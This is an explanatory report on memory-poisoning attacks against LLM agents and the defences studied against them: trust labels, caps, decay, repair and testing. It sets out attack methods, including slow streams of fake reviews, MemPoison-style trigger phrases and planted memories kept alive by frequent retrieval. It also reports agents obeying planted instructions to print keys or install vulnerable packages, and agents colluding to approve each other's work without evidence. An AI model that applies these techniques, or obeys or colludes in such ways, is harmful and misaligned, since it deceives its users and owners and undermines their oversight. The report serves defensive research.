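The two confirming sources must also be independent. When Louck simulated two compromised sources that shared a provider, attacks succeeded in 67% of cases if the software only counted sources, and in none if it checked for shared providers. Attacks using two separately compromised sources still succeeded in 67% of cases until Louck required a third confirmation.

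The guarantee does not cover answers that trigger no action. An attacker who slowly shifts an agent's memory could still make it recommend one supplier over another, and a person might then place the order.

### Labels, enforcement and merging

Showing the labels to the model may not be enough. In *Ask, Forget, Repair*, Motwani (2026) gave six current models a series of office tasks with single planted items in the documents. Without a defence, between 2% and 93% of the planted items later caused a wrong action, depending on the model. When the models could see which memories were untrusted, the rate fell to 0–1% for four of them, but only to 15% for GPT-6.1 Terra and 67% for Llama 4 Maverick. When the software also enforced the labels, no attacks succeeded on five models and about 5% succeeded on Llama, in each case because a simulated user approved a false detail.

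Labels can also do damage when the agent merges memories. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes that a claim derived from several sources should have no more authority than the least authoritative source supporting it. This stops an attacker from gaining trust for false content by mixing it with true content. But when Motwani's software applied a similar rule to whole entries, merging a user's statement with an outside note on the same topic made the user's statement untrusted too. An attacker could use this to make the agent trust the user's statements less. With labels alone, 55 of Claude Sonnet 5.5's 130 exchanges with the user concerned details that the user had already supplied. Keeping trusted and untrusted entries separate during merging solved the problem.

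### Can the agent still learn from outside content?

Suppliers sometimes make genuine changes to their bank accounts and announce them by email. *Accept Changes, Reject Attacks* (2026) notes that outdated memory and poisoned memory call for opposite decisions about what to write. A strict limit on outside sources can therefore leave an agent with old facts. In Singh's tests, accuracy fell from 100% to 54% when true corrections arrived through a channel with a trust of 0.3.

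One reply is to let the user approve useful facts. In Motwani's tests, each legitimate outside fact required one exchange with the user the first time an action depended on it, which affected 14% of requests. After that, the agent treated the fact as the user's own. Trusted records can also serve as approval. When Louck removed the rule that lets two trusted sources confirm an outside detail, the share of tasks completed fell from 96% to 77%. How often real workplaces have two such sources is unknown.

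Users can also share the work of approving entries. In a simulated community of 120 users, Jiang and colleagues found that each user needed 38% fewer approvals when they could reuse other people's endorsements. The filter may still hold back useful knowledge. On telecom support tasks without an attacker, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an average completion score of 0.65 with no shared knowledge, 0.80 with endorsed entries and 0.88 with unfiltered ones. The endorsed and unfiltered sets differed in content and length, so the gap only roughly indicates how much the filter lowered the score.

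How well approval works depends on the person giving it. When Motwani's simulated user approved half of the false details, attacks on Llama succeeded 15% of the time. A slow push would be even harder for users to catch, because each request could look reasonable alone. Someone who approves a hundred genuine-looking reviews one at a time might not notice that they all favour the same supplier. Jiang and colleagues suggest combining related memories, reviewing what they mean together and asking for fresh approval of the result, but leave this for future work.

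## Does letting old memories fade work?

Decay reduces the weight of stored content over time, so a false entry that passed every check should eventually stop mattering. Unlike caps and source labels, decay doesn't require someone to decide in advance how much an input should count.

The usual rule is exponential decay, in which the weight falls by the same fraction in every period:

weight after time t = starting weight × e^(−λt)

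The half-life, the time the weight takes to halve, is about 0.69/λ. If the weight falls by 10% a day, λ is about 0.105 and the half-life is 6.6 days.

### Attackers who leave and attackers who stay

Suppose the supplier's score has no cap but loses 10% a day. Planted reviews raise it to 100, and then the attacker stops. The score falls to 48 after a week and below 10 on day 22. The purchasing agent then resumes its checks even if no one has complained about the supplier, which wouldn't happen with a cap alone.

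If the attacker instead posts one review a day, the score stops rising once the daily gain equals the daily loss, and then moves between about 9 and 10, on the edge of the exemption. With two reviews a day, it stays between 18 and 20, and the checks stay off indefinitely. An attacker who starts from zero and posts two reviews a day reaches 10 on the seventh day.

Decay therefore limits the damage from an attacker who leaves, but one who stays can sustain it by continuing to pay, and the price can be low. A rating cost 5.5 cents on Ethereum, so two a day would cost about $40 a year.

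Faster decay makes the attack harder, but it also hurts honest suppliers who get few reviews. At 10% a day, the total for a supplier with one good review a week never gets above 1.9. If the software stores an average instead of a sum, faster decay makes that average easier for an attacker to move, as a shorter window does.

Decay is more useful against long good records. With the beta reputation score, an agent with 998 good reports needs 249 bad ones to fall below 0.8. If each new report reduces the weight of all earlier ones by 1%, the weighted total can never exceed 100, and 22 bad reports are enough, however long the good record was.

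### Agents that keep their own memories fresh

In a text memory, the attacker may not need to come back at all, because many systems measure a memory's age from its last use. *Embedded AI Companion System on Edge Devices* (2026) adopts a rule from an earlier system called MemoryBank:

retention = e^(−t/S)

Here t is the number of days since the agent last used the memory, and S is the memory's strength, which starts at 1 and rises by 1 with each use. If the software drops memories whose retention is below 10%, an unused memory lasts 2.3 days. A memory that the agent has used ten times lasts 25 days after its last use, and one used a hundred times lasts 233 days. The strength is itself a running sum with no upper limit, so the decay rule can wind up.

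In *Compaction, decay and reinforcement in a two-tier conversational memory*, Edogun, Obigwe and Mehmood (2026) use a rule that makes a fact's lifetime grow even faster with repeated retrieval. Each retrieval restores the fact's full weight and slows its later decay. An ordinary fact that the agent never retrieves drops out of working memory after 46 turns of conversation, while one retrieved ten times lasts 206 turns. By their formula, a fact retrieved fifty times would last about 83,000 turns.

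Other designs slow the growth in a memory's strength. In *SuperLocalMemory V3.3* (2026), strength rises with the logarithm of the number of uses, so the hundredth use adds far less than the first. *FadeMem* (2026) gives a memory a smaller boost the more often the agent has used it recently. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* proposes decay as a safeguard, but it measures a memory's age from the last successful retrieval, so each successful retrieval resets that age to zero.

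Refreshing memories each time they are used makes sense for genuine memories, since a fact that keeps coming up is probably worth keeping. But an attacker can word a false entry to match common requests, and the user's own requests will then keep refreshing it without further effort from the attacker.

Several products renew memories in a similar way:

- LangChain, whose tools many developers use to build agents, lets them set an expiry time for stored items. By default, reading an item or finding it in a search restarts the timer, so an agent could renew an entry without acting on it. Developers can change this so that only writes restart the timer.
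- GitHub deletes anything in Copilot's memory that goes unused for 28 days, but the timer may restart when its coding assistant successfully validates and uses an entry.
- In the Memory Bank service from Google Cloud, updating a memory restarts its expiry time.
- OpenClaw can promote notes to a long-term memory file. How often the agent recalled a note counts for 35% of the promotion score, and recency for only 15%. A planted note that keeps matching requests could therefore become long-term memory instead of fading. According to OpenClaw's *Dreaming* page, this feature is off by default.

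Stopping reads from renewing a memory's lifetime would not fully solve the problem, because any new copies the agent writes, as in MemoryDojo, start with a full lifetime.

Copilot's method is safer because it ties renewal to evidence. Each fact about a codebase comes with references to the lines of code that support it, and the agent should check those lines before using the fact. If the code still supports the fact and the fact is useful, the agent stores it again with a new date. GitHub (2026) tested this by planting false memories that contradicted the code. The agents noticed the contradiction and corrected the memory in every test case, though GitHub doesn't say how many there were. This check doesn't work for claims that code can't confirm, such as that a supplier is reliable, and even Copilot relies on its own judgement to decide whether a user's preferences still apply.

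An agent may also still be able to retrieve a faded memory. In the system built by Edogun and colleagues, a fact whose weight falls below 0.1 moves to an archive, which the agent searches on every query. The researchers tried using the weight to rank search results, but their measure of whether the agent could reach the right answer fell by 5.3 points, so they left this feature off. Decay in this system therefore mostly determines where a fact is stored. They did not test the system against attacks, but the agent could presumably still retrieve a planted fact from the archive.

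### What happened to planted memories in tests

*Forget to Improve* (Wu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest comparison of age and source. It studies small agents that run on local devices with little storage. When the agent kept everything, an attack using four planted entries succeeded 75% of the time. Deleting the oldest or least recently used entries shrank the memory from 287 to 107 kilobytes but left the attack's success rate at 75%.

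Their own method, CURATOR, scores each entry by its expected value minus its expected harm, divided by its size, and discards the lowest-scoring entries. The harm estimate includes a provenance term, based on where the entry came from, whether it reads like an instruction and how far it has reinforced itself across sessions. With CURATOR, the memory was again 107 kilobytes, and no attacks succeeded. When the researchers removed only the provenance term, the attack success rate returned to 75%.

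Wu and colleagues also looked at planted entries already in memory. Within three rounds of clean-up, these fell to a fifth of their initial presence, while genuine entries stayed. The researchers credit the provenance term for this result too. Since age-based deletion achieved so little, the passage of time probably contributed very little.

The term does not prove where an entry came from, and when attackers forged entries to look like the agent's own, up to 30% of attacks succeeded with fifteen planted entries. The weight given to harm also needs care, because a very high setting made the agent discard useful memories.

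*MemPoison* tested forgetting against a stronger attack, which plants one memory instead of pushing gradually. The attacker writes one sentence linking a false claim to a trigger, so that the memory software stores them together. The trigger is a short phrase that activates the claim when it appears in a later request. It resembles a name because memory software tends to keep names unchanged when it rewrites text. The attack worked in 77% to 95% of triggered requests across three kinds of agent and three memory systems, each starting with 2,000 legitimate entries.

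The researchers then continued with ordinary conversation while the memory system forgot old material. Between 10 and 40 rounds, attack success fell from 95% to 90%, while accuracy on ordinary questions fell slightly more, from 94% to 86%. The researchers explain that an attacker can present the planted memory as important, which makes the software more likely to keep it. Forty rounds is a short test, though, and the planted memory might have faded in a longer one.

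### When the trust score is wrong

Decay might work better if it started from a good estimate of how far to trust each entry. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) built such a defence for an agent that answers questions about patient records. The defence gives each candidate memory a trust score between 0 and 1 and stores only those that score high enough. Stored entries lose trust as they age, and the agent ignores any that fall below a threshold. The researchers expected the memory to recover on its own as old poisoned entries lost trust.

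The agent received 101 malicious queries, many designed to make it confuse one patient with another. With GPT-4o-mini, 23 candidate memories reached the scoring stage. None scored above 0.4, and the software rejected all of them, including harmless ones, which kept malicious entries out but left the memory empty.

With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the software stored 82 of 151 candidates, all with a perfect score of 1.0. Of these, 54 were malicious. A simulated filter with a threshold of 0.5 removed none of them.

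Sunil and colleagues conclude that the thresholds need careful calibration. That might help in the first run, where a lower threshold would have let something in. It could not have fixed the second run, because every rejected entry scored 0.4 or less and every stored one scored 1.0, so any threshold in between gives the same result. The problem there was the scores themselves, which came partly from the model's own assessment.

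Neither run really tested decay. The first left nothing to decay, and the second did not track the entries as they aged. If it had, the malicious entries and the 28 harmless ones would have started with equal trust, so those of the same age would have faded by the same amount.

### Fading only what looks suspicious

A more selective approach is to fade suspicious memories quickly and restore the rest. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting is Not Always Bad*, do this with a system called DREAM. It adds a little random noise to each memory's embedding and measures how much the memory changes in several respects. Memories that look unusually fragile gain suspicion. In each round, the decay rate of a memory that isn't being restored is

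λ = λ₀ × (1 + k × suspicion) × (1 − usefulness),

where suspicion and usefulness both run from 0 to 1, λ₀ is the basic rate and k sets how much suspicion matters. The retrieval score is the memory's similarity to the request multiplied by its weight, so a faded memory rarely reaches the agent.

In one test on patient records, the success rate of an attack with an optimised trigger fell from 100% to 2.1%, while accuracy on ordinary questions rose from 71% to 85%. The success rate of an attack that used ordinary-looking queries fell from 91% to 1.6%. These results are much better than those of age-based forgetting, and they again come from using a signal other than age.

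The formula has a weakness that a patient attacker might exploit. With k at 10, one of the values tested, a fully suspicious memory with no record of usefulness fades eleven times as fast as normal, but one with a usefulness of 0.9 fades only 1.1 times as fast. An attacker could therefore protect a planted memory by making it give good advice most of the time. Suspicion also shrinks each round the memory looks normal, so after enough such rounds the memory no longer counts as suspicious.

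DREAM assumes that only a small share of the memory is malicious, and it compares each entry with the store's average. A hundred planted reviews that resemble genuine ones might not stand out, and enough of them would shift the average.

### What fading loses and forgives

Some facts matter even though they rarely come up. A user may mention a penicillin allergy once, and the assistant may not need it for years. A 28-day limit would delete a note about a company's yearly procedure long before anyone needed it again. It could also delete a standing rule, such as never paying a new account without phoning the supplier first. If the planted claim about the supplier matches every invoice and the rule matches very few requests, refreshing memories on use keeps the planted claim and lets the rule expire.

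Fading can also remove legitimate memories that were protecting the agent. In another experiment, Sunil and colleagues tried 50 wordings of an attack on GPT-4o-mini. The attack succeeded 62% of the time when the memory started empty, but only about 7% of the time when it held six legitimate records, two of them about the targeted patient. An agent that forgets such records may become easier to attack. The experiment covered only one pair of patients, so the size of the effect may differ in other cases.

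Records of bad conduct fade too, which makes on-off attacks easier. Ten complaints put a supplier with no other reviews at −20, but after 22 days without new reviews the score is back to about −2. In the beta example with 1% decay, an agent that has just fallen below 0.8 needs only three good reports to get back above it.

### Different rates for different content

One answer to both problems is to let some content fade more slowly. Edogun and colleagues use three rates: core facts about the user never fade, ordinary facts lose about 5% of their weight per turn, and passing details lose half. CAPTURE's three layers of preferences follow the same idea. An allergy would belong in the slowest group, but a firm prohibition is better kept outside the fading memory, in a file the agent reloads but can't edit.

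The slow group then becomes the obvious target. If the software chooses the rate from the wording, the attacker will write "the user always wants" instead of "the user wants today", much as the attacker in *MemPoison* presents a claim as important. It would be safer to base the rate on the source, so that an entry decays more slowly than normal only after the user or a trusted record has confirmed it. None of these studies tested that rule.

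Good and bad evidence can fade at different rates. Suppose an attacker posts two fake reviews a day while one genuine complaint arrives each week. If both fade by 10% a day, the score stays above 14 and the checks remain off. If complaints fade by only 1% a day, they build up, and the score starts to dip below 10 around the sixth complaint. The attacker can respond by posting more reviews, so this too only increases the effort an attack takes. Slower fading also makes false complaints more powerful, since a competitor who posts one a week could keep an honest supplier's score down for months.

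## How can an agent be restored once its memory is corrupted?

Caps and decay work whether or not anyone notices an attack. By the time an owner notices one, the bad content is already in memory, and the agent may have acted on it and stored the results. The table lists four ways to repair the memory, from narrowest to widest.

| Repair | What the owner must know | What the agent loses | How it can fail |
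|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the entries responsible | Which entries caused the behaviour | Those entries, and any true content in them | Copies and summaries remain |
| Roll back to a snapshot | A date before the attack began | Everything learned since | The snapshot already contains part of the attack |
| Rebuild from logs | Which logged inputs to trust | Anything missing from the logs or wrongly excluded | The rebuild takes in the attacker's inputs again |
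| Wipe everything | Only that something is wrong | Everything | The cause lies outside the part wiped |

None of these can take back a payment or an email that the agent has already sent.

### Finding the memory responsible

Deleting a planted entry usually works if the owner knows which one it is. *MemPoison* tested this by deleting the known entry and letting the agent retrieve from memory again. More than 90% of the poisoned responses became clean.

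Finding the entry is harder because its text may look ordinary. *memorywire* (2026), which proposes a common format for memory operations, reports a test of seven clean-up procedures on a store with 30 planted entries. The developers designed the test, which scores each procedure from 0 to 1 on how well it removes the planted content, keeps useful content and prevents the attack from returning. Deleting everything from untrusted sources scored highest, at 0.64, while detectors that looked for suspicious content scored 0.036.

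Another way to find the cause is to remove a memory and see whether the behaviour changes. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) tried this on a team of three agents that write reports using a shared store of policy documents. The attacker uploads one document that looks like a compliance policy, and the agents begin to include forbidden details such as customer numbers. An existing log-based diagnostic method attributed the violations to the model in all 64 cases, an error the researchers call the misattribution gap. An owner who believed this diagnosis would retrain the model and leave the document in place, so the violations would return.

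Their own method starts from a confirmed violation. It removes stored documents one at a time, beginning with those the agents retrieve most often, and reruns the task several times after each removal. If the violation stops in most reruns, the method identifies the document just removed as the cause.

This method found the planted document in 21 of 25 attacks. In one of the four failures, the violation did not reappear even with the document in place, so the researchers exclude that case and report 87.5%. In the other three, removing the document did not stop the violation, because one model kept inferring the forbidden identifiers from clinical vocabulary that had built up in memory. The method raised no false alarms in 14 clean cases, but one with a 10% false-alarm rate would also raise none nearly a quarter of the time. The search was also fairly easy, because each attack used a single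 document written to match all three agents' queries, which would tend to put it near the top of the list.

### DriftGuard: predicting the effect of a memory

Rerunning a task for every suspect memory is slow, and Ahad and colleagues' method begins only after harm has occurred. Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DriftGuard*, do the reruns in advance and use them to train a model that predicts a memory's effect before the agent acts. Their system works as follows:

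1. The researchers save a task at the point just before the agent acts. From there they run it to the end twice, once with the retrieved memories unchanged and once with one of them neutralised. To neutralise a memory, a language model rewrites it without the suspect instruction but keeps its harmless facts.
2. They record four possible effects of the change: the agent's next action differs, a successful attack now fails, a policy violation disappears, or a failed task now succeeds.
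3. They repeat each pair of runs three times and keep the majority result for each effect.
4. They train a small language model to predict the four effects from information available before the action, such as the user's request, the history so far and the retrieved memories.
5. When the agent is in use, this model scores each memory the agent retrieves. If any of the four predicted probabilities reaches a threshold, another language model rewrites that memory before the agent reads it.

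In one example, an agent booking a flight retrieves five memories. One looks suspicious but is harmless, while another looks routine but contains the attacker's payment address. Only neutralising the memory with the address stops the agent from leaking the user's credentials.

DriftGuard's method resembles back-calculation, which corrects a controller's stored sum using the difference between two outputs. For DriftGuard, the two outputs are the agent's behaviour with and without the suspect instruction. A controller can calculate the difference exactly, but DriftGuard has to estimate it from past replays.

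As a live defence, DriftGuard cut the attack success rate from 20–77% to 3–6% across three attacks and three benchmarks. In the hardest case, it also raised the share of tasks the agent completed from 12% to 56%. It added about 1.5 seconds and 1,000 tokens per task, while replaying the task on the spot took roughly 20 times as long. Training takes much more computation. With four memories retrieved at each step, it requires 12 altered runs alone for every action in the training data.

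DriftGuard is less reliable for deciding which memories an owner should delete. On Dash and colleagues' MPBench, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent's model, about 4% of retrieved memories were harmful. At a setting that wrongly flags 10% of harmless memories, DriftGuard found 55% of the harmful ones, compared with 40% for the best general-purpose model. Out of 1,000 retrieved memories, it would correctly flag about 23 and wrongly flag 96. Deleting every flagged memory would therefore remove about four harmless memories for each harmful one, whereas a false flag does little damage if the memory is rewritten and the rewrite keeps its facts.

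This 55% can't be compared directly with Ahad and colleagues' 87.5%. Their search starts from a confirmed violation and looks for its one cause, whereas DriftGuard has to judge each memory before anything has gone wrong. The live results also depend on a threshold that the researchers set separately for each benchmark using labelled examples of attacks, which few owners would have.

### Memories that act together

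Both methods change one memory at a time, so they can miss a group of memories that have the same effect. If three notes each say that a supplier is exempt from checks, removing any one of them doesn't change the agent's behavior, so all three look harmless. A slow push makes this problem much worse. In the supplier example, an investigator would have to remove 91 of the 100 planted reviews together before the agent resumed its checks.

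Fragments that cause harm only in combination are easier to find, because removing any one of them stops the harm. But if the combination includes a true fact, removing it also stops the harm, so it will look as harmful as the false ones.

Pan, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their training data do not capture interactions between memories. Ahad and colleagues suggest testing groups of entries, starting with the most likely, but the number of possible groups grows exponentially, and 20 suspect entries can form more than a million. It might be more practical to remove everything from one source or one week and narrow the search from there. Neither study tested this approach, and an attacker who used many accounts over many months would make it harder.

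### What deletion leaves behind

Yang and colleagues found that agents often retrieve later copies of planted content as well as the original entry. In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) measured how much survives deletion, using secret codes instead of attacks. In each pair of runs, one agent stored a code and built a summary of its memory, and the researchers then deleted the original record. The other agent never saw the code. With a single question, the researchers recovered the code from the first agent in 68% of 200 cases, and never from the second. The summary copied the records word for word, so the result provides little evidence about summaries that a model writes in its own words.

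In another experiment, no complete copy of the code remained in memory, but its three parts were still in separate records, along with a rule for joining them. A search for the deleted text would have found nothing, yet three small models reconstructed the code in 62% to 99% of cases.

Recovery fell to zero when the researchers also removed or rebuilt every stored item derived from the deleted record. They needed a complete list of which items came from which records to do this. A filter that stopped the agent from writing the code back to memory was not enough, because it left existing copies in place.

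Deleting more content raises the risk of losing something useful. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to repair their own poisoned memories, using a general request that did not name the planted content. On average, the agents removed or neutralised that content in 86.3% of cases, but in only 56.1% did they do so without losing any memories they were supposed to keep. This second figure varied greatly with the rest of the software. With the same memory system and model, it was 88% in OpenClaw and 21% in HERMES.

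Sometimes a malicious instruction is embedded in an otherwise legitimate memory from a trusted source. In the *memorywire* test, no automatic procedure short of wiping the store could remove such an instruction. The project's recovery tool sets suspected cases aside for a person to review.

The software should also tell the agent that something is missing. *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting* (2026) deleted parts of coding agents' working histories. When the deletion left fragments of text, one agent sometimes mistook them for damage to the code and tried to repair it. The researchers suggest this may partly explain why that agent did worse with the fragments than with an explicit notice in place of the deleted content.

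### Rolling back to a snapshot

A rollback restores the whole memory as it stood on an earlier date, so the owner doesn't have to find every copy of a bad entry. It works best when the problem has a clear start date, as with the OpenAI update that made GPT-4o flatter users. A single planted memory may also have a clear date if the software records when it stored each entry.

A slow attack has no such date, because the agent's state starts to change long before its behaviour does. Suppose an attacker posts one good review of the supplier each day for 100 days. The agent skips its checks from day 10, so the owner might restore the snapshot from day 9. The agent then resumes its checks, but nine planted reviews remain in its memory, and the next one makes it skip them again. To remove the attack completely, the owner has to go back to day 0 and lose everything the agent has learned since, about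 every supplier.

The owner may not have a snapshot that old. If the software keeps snapshots for 30 days and the owner discovers the attack on day 100, the oldest snapshot already has a score of 70. Restoring the checks would still take 31 complaints.

Testing each snapshot on the same requests, as Al-Tawaha and colleagues did, can show when the agent's behaviour changed, but not when the attack began.

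### Rebuilding from logs

The owner can use logs to recover the honest work that a rollback would lose. They start from an early snapshot or an empty memory and run the logged inputs through the update rule again, leaving out those that came from the attacker. This is simple addition if the memory is a score, but a language model has to rewrite a summary or a set of notes, which takes time, costs money, and may not give the same result.

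Uyar's *Selective Revocation and Replay* compared selective repair of an agent's memory with narrower and wider repairs in a small simulation. In one task, a malicious file tells an agent to consult a restricted document whenever someone asks about expenses. The agent stores this instruction along with a useful fact about meal limits. All the repairs stopped the attack, but deleting the file's record and wiping the memory both left the agent unable to answer later questions that depended on what it had legitimately learned. Rolling back the memory and replaying the later history preserved 75% of those answers, as did the selective repair, which revoked everything derived from the file and repeated only the affected memory writes. After detection, the selective repair took 9 model calls and the rollback took 17, compared with 8 without any repair.

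That saving applied only to memories stored as separate entries. When the agent kept a rolling summary, the selective method always fell back to a full rollback, probably because each summary builds on the one before. The simulation used fixed rules, but a smaller test with a real model gave similar results for separate entries. The attack stayed active in all six unrepaired runs and in none of the six repaired ones.

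In *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared ways to repair 150 failed tasks in which the faulty memories were already known. Some of these memories came from an attacker, while others were out of date, belonged to the wrong user or contained a summarising error. Their method follows recorded links from each faulty memory to the claims, actions and later memories that depend on it. It keeps anything with independent support and reruns only the steps that affect the final answer.

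| Repair | Correct answer after repair | Of those, wrong when asked again | Legitimate memories kept | Model calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wipe the memory | 40.7% | 19.7% | 0% | 4.0 |
| Delete every memory the agent retrieved | 34.0% | 43.1% | 78.9% | 4.1 |
| Trace the damage and rerun affected steps | 85.3% | 26.6% | 100% | 5.7 |
| Trace the damage and rerun all repeatable steps | 84.0% | 7.1% | 100% | 24.0 |

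The narrower rerun corrected the immediate answer as often as the wider one, but was much more likely to leave the memory in a state that caused the same mistake later. An owner who checks only that the agent now answers correctly could therefore miss an incomplete repair. The results come from a single set of runs with GPT-4o, an older model.

Both studies assume that someone has already identified the bad content, which is difficult when the attack is gradual. Running all 100 planted reviews through the update rule again would produce the same score of 100. If the owner recognised 80 of them as fake and left them out, the score would still be 20 and the checks would stay off. Recovery also requires complete logs that the agent cannot edit.

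### Wiping everything

A full wipe requires no diagnosis, but it has to cover every place where the agent stores the behaviour. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tested this on pairs of agents that had learned to approve each other's work without the evidence their rules required. Their memory consisted of past messages, private reflections and the reasons given for earlier verdicts. Wiping all of it ended the behaviour in all 15 saved histories for each of the three models.

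Removing only one of the three parts usually didn't stop the behaviour, which continued in eight of nine combinations of model and part, although sometimes at a lower rate. GPT-6 Luna stopped when it lost its past messages, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash continued in nearly every round whichever part Cahyono removed. An owner who clears the chat history but leaves the agent's notes could therefore see no improvement. The agents had developed this habit without an attacker, so the experiment doesn't show how well partial wipes work against planted memories.

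Even a complete wipe of an agent's memory won't help for long if the cause lies outside the memory, such as in a poisoned document the agent will read again. Sunil and colleagues also found that an empty memory is much easier to attack than one with a few legitimate records. The owner should block the attacker's route before wiping the memory, then reload some trusted records before the agent resumes work.

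### When the attacker wants a reset

An attacker who can't control an agent's memory may still benefit from making the owner erase it. None of these studies tested this, but a supplier with a bad record would have a motive. After ten complaints its score is −20, and it needs 30 good reviews to earn an exemption from checks. If it plants some conspicuously malicious entries and the owner wipes the memory, its score returns to zero and it needs only ten good reviews. This gives it much the same advantage as returning under a new name, without having to register again.

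Attackers could abuse narrower repairs in a similar way. An attacker could attach a malicious instruction to a true fact, so that a clean-up removes both. If the owner deletes everything from a compromised source, the attacker could make the agent lose useful information, such as a competitor's price updates, by planting something in the channel that carries it. The losses that Chen and colleagues measured suggest that even an ordinary repair request could do some of this damage.

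One safeguard is to make deletion reversible. The *memorywire* tool can preview a clean-up before carrying it out, and by default it hides deleted entries from the agent but lets the owner restore them. Complaints and firm prohibitions could also go in a separate record that an ordinary reset doesn't erase. That record would also keep a competitor's false complaints, so the owner would still need a way to correct individual entries.

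## How do you test an agent for slow corruption of its memory?

Repairs get harder the longer an attack goes unnoticed, so it helps to know before release how far a patient attacker could push an agent and how quickly it would recover. The usual tests can't show this. AgentDojo, a well-known benchmark for planted instructions, has 629 security test cases, but each attack takes place within a single task. Long-term memory benchmarks cover many sessions, but *MemRiskBench* (2026) points out that they measure recall or the accuracy of answers, not risk.

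The purchasing agent from the earlier examples would pass a test that starts with an empty memory and scores one session. One planted review raises the supplier's score from 0 to 1, and the agent still checks the supplier. If the tester resets the memory each time, the agent would pass a hundred such tests, even though ten planted reviews in a row without a reset would make it stop checking the supplier.

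Newer benchmarks fix part of this. Dash and colleagues add a second session, and Yang and colleagues follow an agent through dozens of sessions and can first fill its memory by replaying old conversations. But both mainly measure what happens after an attacker plants something in the agent's memory once.

### A protocol for a slow attack

A team could test for a slow push as follows:

1. Choose a fixed set of probe tasks and record how the agent normally handles them. For the purchasing agent, these might be 20 orders, some of them with an ordinary warning sign such as a changed bank account. An agent with a saturated memory would ignore the warning.
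2. Give the agent a realistic honest history, then make two copies of it. Both copies receive the same further honest inputs in the same order. One also receives the attacker's inputs, while the other receives harmless text of the same length.
3. Attack with each of the four input patterns below, starting from a fresh pair of copies each time.
4. At regular intervals, save both memories and run the probe tasks on the saved versions. Probing the live agent could change the result, because the agent may store what it did or restart the expiry timer on a memory it reads.
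5. Stop the attack, but continue the honest inputs and the probes until the two copies behave alike again or a time limit passes.

A growing memory or a change in the work can also alter an agent's behaviour, so only the difference between the copies counts as the attacker's effect.

The four input patterns exploit different weaknesses:

- One strong write, such as a note claiming that the purchasing department has waived checks, shows whether a single entry is enough.
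- A constant stream of weak writes shows whether small effects add up, and where they level off.
- A slowly rising stream starts with very few or very mild writes and increases them. It tests defences that judge each input against recent ones, like the anomaly detector whose centre an attacker could drag.
- Good conduct followed by bad shows how long a good record protects a source that has started to cheat.

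### What to measure

Five measures describe the result:

- **Shift per write** is the difference between the attacked and honest copies, divided by the number of planted writes. If the attacked copy approves 30% of suspicious orders after 50 writes and the honest copy approves 10%, the shift is 0.4 percentage points per write.
- **Writes needed to change a decision** is the number of planted writes before the agent first does something on a probe task that the honest copy does not.
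- **Final shift at a given attacker share** is the difference at which the copies level off when the attacker supplies, say, 10% of inputs.
- **Recovery time** runs, in honest inputs or days, from the end of the attack until the attacked copy behaves like the honest copy.
- **Real updates wrongly rejected** is the share of genuine changes that the agent fails to adopt. The honest history must include some, such as a supplier that really has moved to a new bank.

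The last measure matters because an agent that never updates its memory would do perfectly on the other four.

### The supplier example under four defences

Suppose a team tests the purchasing agent with its usual rule (+1 for a good review, −2 for a complaint, no checks while the score is 10 or more). The attacker posts two good reviews a day for 50 days. The cap limits the score to 10, and decay removes 10% of it at the start of each day. The agent decides at the end of each day whether to check the supplier.

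| Measure | No defence | Cap | Decay | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted reviews needed to switch off the checks | 10 | 10 | 14 | 14 |
| Score after 100 planted reviews | 100 | 10 | 19.9 | 10 |
| Days to recover, with one complaint a day | 46 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Days to recover, with no complaints | never | never | 7 | 1 |
| Planted reviews a week that keep the checks off despite one weekly complaint | 2 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
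| Weeks for an honest supplier with one good review a week to earn the exemption | 10 | 10 | never | never |

Using both defences gives the best recovery time, but the last row shows that with decay, an honest supplier with a weekly review never earns the exemption. The team would have to lower the threshold or slow the decay, then run the test again.

The result also depends on the attacker's schedule. Suppose the attacker posts the same 100 reviews at a rising rate, with none for the first ten days, then one, two, three and four a day for ten days each. With decay alone, the score ends at 34.7 instead of 19.9, and recovery takes six daily complaints instead of three. A team that tested only the constant stream would underestimate the damage.

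The figures for recovery with complaints also apply to a supplier that earns its 100 reviews honestly and then starts to cheat, if the cheating produces one complaint a day.

### What later sessions reveal

In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) ran a short version of such a test on the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. They placed a malicious instruction in a file that the agent treats as trusted notes, so their results cover only what happens after a single instruction has been planted. In early trials, they had found it difficult to get the agents to write such instructions into their own files.

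Each sequence had three sessions. In the first, the user gave the agent an ordinary task that could trigger the instruction. In the second, the agent worked on an unrelated task and might tidy up its notes. In the third, it got another task that could trigger the instruction. The researchers ran each sequence ten times and checked at the end whether the instruction was still in the files. The table shows some of the results.

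| Model and planted instruction | Obeyed in first session | Obeyed in third session | Still stored at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, add code that prints a private key | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, add code that prints a private key | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, install a vulnerable package | 80% | 10% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, install a vulnerable package | 70% | 90% | 100% |
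| GPT-5.5, recommend a particular credit card | 100% | 90% | 100% |

A one-session test would have missed that the private-key attack on Haiku grew stronger because of code the agent itself had written. In the first session, Haiku often wrote the malicious code into a program. In the third, it found that code in the project and seems to have taken it for normal practice.

Haiku appeared to improve on the package attack mostly because the package was already there, so it stopped installing it. Each probe task therefore needs a fresh working environment, even when the memory carries over, unless the team wants to measure the effect of earlier work.

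A test should inspect the agent's memory as well as its actions. Opus refused every time to print the key but left the instruction in place, where a weaker model could later follow it. GPT-5.2 never installed the package, but in one case it moved the instruction into the file that Codex loads automatically at the start of every session. A test that scored only actions would have counted that case as a successful defence.

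The order of attacks mattered too. Opus installed the package in 70% of runs when the package attack came first, but never when it came after the private-key attack, perhaps because that more obvious attack had made Opus more cautious. A team that tests several attacks on the same memory could therefore overestimate its agent's safety.

### When the harm comes before the alarm

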